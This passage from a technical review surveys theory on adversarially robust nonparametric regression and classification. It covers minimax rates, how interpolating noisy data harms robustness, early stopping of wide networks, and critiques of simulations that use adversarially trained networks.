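An estimator with the best sup-norm rate is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate for all three. The piecewise polynomial estimator with the standard window attains the exact minimax rate for both the mean squared error and the fixed-truth risk. Imaizumi's corrected network also attains the best rate for all three, up to logarithmic factors, if its training radius is fixed and its pilot has the best sup-norm rate.

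In the zigzag example, the constant function H/2 has a fixed-truth risk of exactly H²/12, the smallest possible. For f* itself, the adversary can always change the output by H/2, so the risk is H²/4, three times as large. With B = 1, β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, the two risks are 0.008 and 0.025. But the constant function also has a mean squared error of 0.008 on clean inputs, which more data cannot reduce. Full accuracy on clean inputs therefore requires a fixed-truth risk three times the minimum in this example.

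A minimax rate describes the worst function in a class, and a particular f* may be much easier. If f* is constant, for example, an attack cannot change the right answer. For a given problem, it matters how much f* varies near typical inputs, which the rate does not measure.

The conclusion depends on the class as well. Hou and colleagues prove a rate of the same form over Sobolev classes, which measure smoothness by the average size of the derivatives:

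n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + r^(2·min(1,s)),

where s is the Sobolev smoothness. When s is at most d/2, these classes contain unbounded functions, which no estimator can learn in the sup-norm. For one such function, Hou and colleagues prove that no continuous estimator can satisfy a bound of this form for all n and r at once. The reason is that an estimate that converges to an unbounded function in mean square must grow arbitrarily tall somewhere. An adversary with a fixed radius can move a fixed share of the inputs there, so the fixed-truth risk grows without limit. An estimator that knows r can avoid this by removing all frequencies above about 1/r from its fit, but it then loses detail that matters on clean inputs. In this case, accuracy and robustness do conflict.

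Robustness and accuracy can also conflict in classification. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) study classification with labels 0 and 1. Without attacks, the best classifier predicts 1 wherever the probability of that label is at least one half. Suppose this probability rises above one half by about h^β in a small, isolated region of width h. If a classifier predicts 1 there, the adversary can flip its prediction for inputs within r of the region's edges, which adds risk of order r. Ignoring the region adds risk of order h^(β+1), its width times the probability margin. A robust classifier should therefore ignore regions narrower than about r^(1/(β+1)), although an accurate one would predict 1 in those that can be detected from the data.

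For β = 1 and r = 0.04, this width is 0.2, five times the attack radius. In regression, if the estimator keeps a small bump, the adversary can change the output by no more than f* changes within distance r. But in classification, a small change in the probability can flip the label and cause a full error. Zhang and colleagues derive the best adversarial rate for each limit on the ordinary excess risk. For some attack radii, every classifier that achieves the optimal rate for ordinary risk has a suboptimal rate for adversarial risk.

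Earlier results for specific models differ on whether robustness conflicts with ordinary accuracy. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Tsipras and coauthors constructed a data distribution for which any classifier with high ordinary accuracy has low robust accuracy. Dobriban and coauthors found that unequal class sizes can have a similar effect in Gaussian mixtures. However, Javanmard and Mehrabi showed that classifiers can be nearly optimal in both ordinary and robust accuracy if the data have a low-dimensional structure.

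Even in regression, the positive result shows only that some estimator is both accurate and robust, and a restricted model may not contain one. In the noiseless linear example of Xing and colleagues, the most robust slope differs from the true slope once r exceeds 0.80, so no linear model can be both the most accurate and the most robust.

A given training method may also miss the minimax rate, and the flattened line indicates that adversarial training on raw outcomes does. With unlimited data, the line's mean squared error is about (2/3)·r^(3/2), and its fixed-truth risk is at least that large, whereas the minimax term is of order r². The ratio of that error to r² is about 3 at r = 0.05 and about 30 at r = 0.0005, and it grows without bound as r shrinks. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* shows that estimators that must fit the training data closely can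 miss the rate as well.

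## Interpolation and gradient training under attack

Most of the bounds so far assume a network too small to fit all the noise and an exact minimiser of the training criterion. In practice, networks are often large enough to match every noisy outcome, and gradient descent finds only an approximate minimiser. A function that passes through every observation is called an interpolant.

Chhor and coauthors proved in 2024 that, without an attack, some interpolants attain the standard rate for the mean squared error. One way to build such an interpolant is to take a good estimate and change it only in a tiny neighbourhood of each Xᵢ, so that it equals Yᵢ at Xᵢ. The spikes this creates can be so narrow that they add almost nothing to the mean squared error, but an adversary can move inputs onto them.

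### The cost of fitting the noise

Peng and Yang work out the damage in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*. They say that an estimator interpolates to within κ if |f̂(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ| ≤ κ at all n observations, so κ = 0 means an exact fit. Among all such estimators, with Gaussian noise and β-smooth f*, the minimax fixed-truth risk has the order of the usual two-term rate plus

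interpolation cost = mean of max { (|noiseᵢ| − κ)₊² : Xᵢ within distance r of X }.

Here (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is 0 if the adversary cannot reach any observation from X.

To prove that the extra term is unavoidable, let f* be zero everywhere. The outcomes are then pure noise, so if f̂ fits each one to within κ, |f̂(Xᵢ)| is at least |noiseᵢ| − κ. The adversary moves a fresh input to the observation within reach that has the largest noise. This argument holds however f̂ was computed, so no architecture or training method can avoid the extra term while fitting the data this closely.

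For the matching upper bound, Peng and Yang start from their piecewise polynomial estimator and change it only at the n observed inputs. At each input, they move the estimate just far enough to be within κ of Yᵢ. The result is discontinuous, but a continuous or even smooth interpolant does equally well if its spikes are narrow enough.

### When the neighbourhoods fill the cube

Suppose inputs are uniform and the adversary may move each coordinate by up to r. The adversary can reach an observation from any input in the cube of side 2r centred on it. The total volume of the n cubes is n(2r)^d, which is also the expected number of observations within reach of a typical input. The cubes overlap at random, so ignoring the boundary, they cover a fraction of about 1 − exp(−n(2r)^d) of the input domain. This fraction is 63 per cent when the total volume is 1 and 99 per cent when it is 4.6.

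When the total volume n(2r)^d is small, an exact fit adds about σ²·n(2r)^d to the robust risk, which is the mean squared noise times the chance that an observation is within the adversary's reach. When many observations are within reach, the adversary can choose the noisiest, and the added risk grows like 2σ²·log(n(2r)^d). Peng and Yang prove that the added risk is of order n·r^d when n·r^d tends to zero, at least a constant when it does not, and of order log(n·r^d) when n·r^d exceeds a multiple of log n.

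The table gives the critical radii for a million observations with β = 1 and σ = 1. At these radii, the harm from the attack equals the standard rate.

| Inputs d | Standard rate | Critical radius, no interpolation | Critical radius, exact interpolation | Radius at which total volume is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 5 × 10^(−11) | 5 × 10^(−7) |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.000016 | 0.0005 |
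| 4 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

With four input variables and r = 0.05, an attacker can reach about 90 observations from an average input, allowing for the boundary. The risk from interpolation is then about 7.5, compared with roughly 0.01 for the two-term rate. If f* takes values between −1 and 1, predicting zero everywhere would be much safer than interpolating, with a fixed-truth risk of at most 1.

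More data makes an interpolant less robust. At the same radius, the loss of robustness is about 0.009 with 100 observations, 0.8 with 10,000 and 7.5 with a million. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. Increasing the input dimension d has the opposite effect, because the observations are further apart and the adversary reaches fewer of them. In the table, the gap between the two critical radii narrows from a factor of 200 million at d = 1 to about three at d = 10. However, the standard rate is much slower in higher dimensions.

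### How close a fit does damage

Interpolation leaves the rate unchanged if κ is at least a suitable multiple of σ√(log n), but a fit that loose is hardly interpolation. The largest of a million normal noise terms is about 5σ, so f* itself typically fits the data to within about 5σ. If κ stays below a fixed multiple of σ, interpolation adds risk of the same order as an exact fit does. In the example with four inputs and r = 0.05, κ = 2σ still adds about 0.7σ². If κ grows, but more slowly than √(log n), and r is at least of order n^(−1/d), the risk cannot shrink at any polynomial rate.

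Peng and Yang apply the theorem to networks whose mean squared training error is at most of order σ²/n, which ensures that every residual is at most of order σ. With a million observations, the training error must fall to about a millionth of the noise variance, and training stops well before that point for many networks.

A calculation that is not in the paper suggests that a much looser fit is also harmful. Let f* be zero and the training error be σ²/100. Then at most 4 per cent of the residuals can exceed σ/2, while about 32 per cent of the noise terms exceed σ in absolute value. From a given input, the adversary can cause an error of at least σ/2 unless the network misses every such noisy observation within reach by more than σ/2. In the example, about 29 of these observations lie near a typical input, so the network has enough large residuals to protect only about an eighth of the cube.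 The fixed-truth risk is therefore at least about 0.2σ², twenty times the training error.

### Simulations and a dataset of cars

Peng and Yang compared six estimators on data with one input, uniform on [−2, 2], and noise of variance 0.5. The table gives the median fixed-truth risk over 100 repetitions for f*(x) = x³ − x and 80 observations. At r = 0.05, an average of two observations lie within r of an input.

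| Estimator | No attack | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.91 of each outcome | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| The same, moved to within 0.3 of each outcome | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with infinite weight at the observations | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Interpolating network with the smallest weights | 0.823 | 2.639 |

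The fourth estimator is the kind that Chhor and coauthors proved optimal without an attack. Its clean error is slightly above that of the ordinary local polynomial, but its error under attack is five times as large. The curse of sample size also appears when f*(x) = x + cos(3x) and r = 0.1. Increasing the sample from 80 to 300 observations lowered the risk of the local polynomial from 0.191 to 0.121, but raised that of its interpolating version from 1.233 to 2.246.

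A second experiment trained a network with three hidden layers to predict fuel consumption, using 300 cars from a dataset of 392. With two inputs, weight and horsepower, the median clean error on the test cars rose by 14 per cent, from 0.595 to 0.681, between epochs 30 and 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The error under an attack of radius 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The attack error was lowest after 20 epochs and the clean error after 30. With all seven predictors, the attack error grew less in relative terms, as the theory predicts for more inputs.

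### Networks in the neural tangent kernel regime

Stopping early can therefore prevent much of the damage, and Hou and colleagues prove this for a particular type of network. When gradient descent corrects the error at an observed input Xᵢ, it also changes the prediction at another point x, in proportion to K(x, Xᵢ). K(x, Xᵢ) is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its weights at x and at Xᵢ. In general K changes during training, but if the network is very wide and its weights have the right scale, each weight moves so little that K stays almost constant. This is called the neural tangent kernel regime.

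In this regime, training becomes a linear problem with an explicit solution. Let M be the n × n matrix with entries K(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), k(x) the vector with entries K(x, Xᵢ), and Y the vector of outcomes. If the network starts at zero and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the prediction at time t is

f̂ₜ(x) = k(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ (I − e^(−tM/n)) Y.

By time t, training has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−λt/n) of any pattern in the outcomes that is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ. Smooth patterns have large eigenvalues, so training fits them first. Rough patterns, which include most of the noise, take much longer.

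Hou and colleagues assume that f* has Sobolev smoothness s > d/2 and that the input density lies between two positive constants. Training uses ordinary least squares, with no adversary. If it stops at time

t = n^((d+1)/(2s+d)),

the fixed-truth risk attains the two-term minimax rate for Sobolev classes. The proof splits the risk into the clean error and the variation of f̂ within distance r. Early stopping keeps the Sobolev norm of f̂ bounded, and this limits how much f̂ can vary on average over short distances. The stopping time depends on s but not on r, so the statistician needs to know how smooth f* is but not how strong the attack will be.

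If training continues forever, f̂ₜ converges to the interpolant with the smallest norm. Hou and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise, this interpolant's fixed-truth risk is at least a constant times log(n·r^d) when n·r^d tends to infinity. The risk grows because the adversary can reach many observations, some with large positive noise and some with large negative noise, and the fitted function passes through all of them. This bound holds for every bounded f*, whereas Peng and Yang's lower bound concerns the worst f* in a class. The proof uses only that the function fits the data exactly, so it also applies to other interpolants.

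The same lower bound holds at any finite time beyond n^(1+6/d). For a million observations, four input variables and s = 2.5, training should stop at t ≈ 2,150, while the lower bound applies from t = 10^15. The true transition probably comes earlier. The smallest eigenvalue of M is of the order of the smallest distance between two input points, which in a random sample is about n^(−2/d), or 0.001 here. Training therefore mostly fits even the slowest pattern by a time of order n/0.001 = 10^9. The theorems do not determine how the risk grows between 2,150 and 10^15.

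Changing the kernel does not solve the problem. Haas and coauthors showed in 2023 that adding a very narrow spike to the neural tangent kernel produces an interpolant whose mean squared error converges for smooth f*, but Hou and colleagues prove that the interpolant's fixed-truth risk still diverges like log(n·r^d).

In their simulations with the exact kernel formula, the risk first fell and then rose with training time on synthetic data with one and five inputs and on a diabetes dataset with ten. The rise was steep with one input, but the risk levelled off in the other two cases. Randomised smoothing, a defence that averages out perturbations at prediction time, kept the risk stable with one input but performed poorly on the other two datasets.

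These theorems describe networks of almost unlimited width. The bound on the gap between a real network and the kernel formula shrinks like m^(−1/12), up to a logarithm, where m is the width. If the constants are set to 1, reducing the bound to 0.1 would require a trillion units per layer. The gap may be much smaller in practice, but Hou and colleagues trained only one real network, which had 100,000 hidden units and was fitted to just ten observations. The theory does not cover narrower networks, in which K changes during training.

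### Can overfitted adversarial training generalise?

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* They consider networks large enough to bring the adversarial training criterion to zero on noisy data. Such a network must equal Yᵢ everywhere within r of Xᵢ. They prove that infinitely many of these networks, with only slightly more than n parameters, still attain the standard rate for the mean squared error, up to logarithmic factors.

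The proof constructs such a network directly. It starts from an accurate network and places a plateau of height Yᵢ over the neighbourhood of each Xᵢ, with steep sides that join it to the rest of the function. Each plateau replaces a good prediction with a noisy one on a cube of side 2r, which adds about σ²·n(2r)^d to the mean squared error. For this to stay below the standard rate, r must be at most of order

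n^(−(4β+d)/(d(2β+d))).

This is the same order as the critical radius for an exact interpolant in Peng and Yang's theorem, so the two papers are consistent. Both allow noisy outcomes and very large networks, and they reach different conclusions because they consider different radii. The damage still requires noise, since every term for it in both papers contains the noise variance and vanishes when that variance is zero.

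Shi, Liu and colleagues also bound the adversarial excess risk, which plateaus increase more than spikes do. An adversary with radius r can reach a plateau from anywhere within 2r of Xᵢ, so the plateaus add about σ²·n(4r)^d to this risk. With four input variables, that is 16 times what very narrow spikes add in an ordinary interpolant. Bringing the adversarial training criterion to zero therefore makes the network less robust than fitting only the observations.

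The theorem also requires r to be less than a sixth of the smallest distance between any two inputs, so that the plateaus do not overlap. For random inputs this is the stricter condition. Among a million uniform points in four dimensions, the closest pair is about 0.0006 apart, so r must be below about 0.0001. But the paper's upper and lower bounds on the adversarial excess risk match only if r is at least n^(−1/(d−1)), which is 0.01 in this example. In more than two dimensions, a large random sample almost never allows a radius that meets both requirements.

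At larger radii, no network can bring the criterion to zero, because some neighbourhoods overlap and the network cannot match two different outcomes at the same point. At r = 0.05 in the example, each neighbourhood overlaps with more than a thousand others. Adversarial training at a realistic radius therefore cannot fit the noise exactly in a low-dimensional regression, but it can still be biased, as the flattened line illustrates.

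Image classification is different because the inputs have thousands of dimensions. Shi, Liu and colleagues cite measurements showing that pictures of different classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, are at least 0.21 apart, while a typical attack has radius 0.03. Large networks can then reach almost zero adversarial training error. In an experiment they cite, such a network had a test error of nearly 50 per cent under attack and just under 20 per cent on clean images. The theorem proves that better minimisers exist for suitable data, but not that gradient descent finds them.

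### Imaizumi's simulations

In the simulations mentioned earlier, Imaizumi did train networks adversarially by gradient methods, for both the ordinary and the corrected criterion. The regression functions were

- 0.3·sin(4πx) − x + 0.5, with one input,
- sin(4πx₁) + cos(2πx₂), with two inputs, and
- 2/(x₁ + 0.01) + 3·log(x₂⁷x₃ + 0.1)·x₄ + 0.1·x₅⁴x₆²x₇, with seven inputs.

The noise variance was 0.0001, 0.01 or 1. Every network had three layers of width 40, and Imaizumi repeated each setting ten times.

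The corrected estimator's sup-norm error fell with n in almost every setting, but the range of sample sizes is too narrow to test a rate. With seven inputs, the standard rate predicts that increasing n from 400 to 1,600 reduces the unsquared error by 14 per cent for β = 1 and by 31 per cent for β = 4. Ten repetitions may be too few to distinguish these reductions, and logarithmic factors make it harder still. The network also had the same size at every n, while the theorem lets it grow. With a fixed size, the approximation error would eventually stop the improvement.

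The experiment with seven input variables also does not test the mechanism behind the theorem, which relies on the neighbourhoods of the observed inputs covering the cube. At the attack radius of 1/8, each neighbourhood has a volume of at most (1/4)^7, so 1,600 of them cover less than 10 per cent of the cube, and adversarial training does not constrain the network on the rest. With one or two input variables, even 400 neighbourhoods cover almost the whole cube.

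The sup-norm error is also difficult to measure in seven dimensions. Imaizumi took the largest error over 10,000 random points. On average, a cube of side 0.27 contains one of these points, so the measurement can easily miss a narrower spike. The third function's first term rises from 18 at x₁ = 0.1 to 200 at x₁ = 0. The largest errors probably occur in that thin strip, where an average over three neighbours is a poor pilot estimate.

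### Inexact maximisation

The theorems for adversarial training assume that the inner loop finds the worst perturbation of every input. For a neural network, the loss can have many local maxima within distance r of an input, and gradient ascent may stop at any of them. The computed criterion is therefore a lower bound on the true one.

Suppose that the final network's true criterion exceeds the computed one by γ, and that its computed criterion is within ε of that of the network f° closest to f*. The computed criterion at f° cannot exceed the true one, so

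true criterion at f̂ ≤ true criterion at f° + ε + γ.

An inexact search thus does harm only when it fails at the final network, since failures at f° can only help. But the step to the sup-norm multiplies both errors by about 2r^(−d), which is 128 for two inputs and r = 1/8. A gap of γ = 0.01 then makes the bound on the squared sup-norm error 1.28, even with a perfect pilot and no approximation error.

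Gradient ascent is likely to miss narrow spikes. If the network is flat around a spike, the gradient there does not indicate where the spike is, and the search finds it only by starting on its slope. When the search misses the spike, the training loss does not penalize it, and the computed criterion can be close to zero while the sup-norm error remains large.

If the network's Lipschitz constant were limited, a search over a fine grid of perturbations would find one nearly as harmful as the worst. But with seven inputs, even ten values per coordinate require ten million evaluations for each observation.

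Research on the outer loop gives mixed results for adversarially trained networks in the neural tangent kernel regime. As Hou and colleagues recount, Gao and coauthors showed in 2019 that adversarial training of a very wide network can find the most robust weights near its starting point if it runs for a suitable time. But Fu and Wang showed in 2025 that such a network eventually becomes less robust if training continues.
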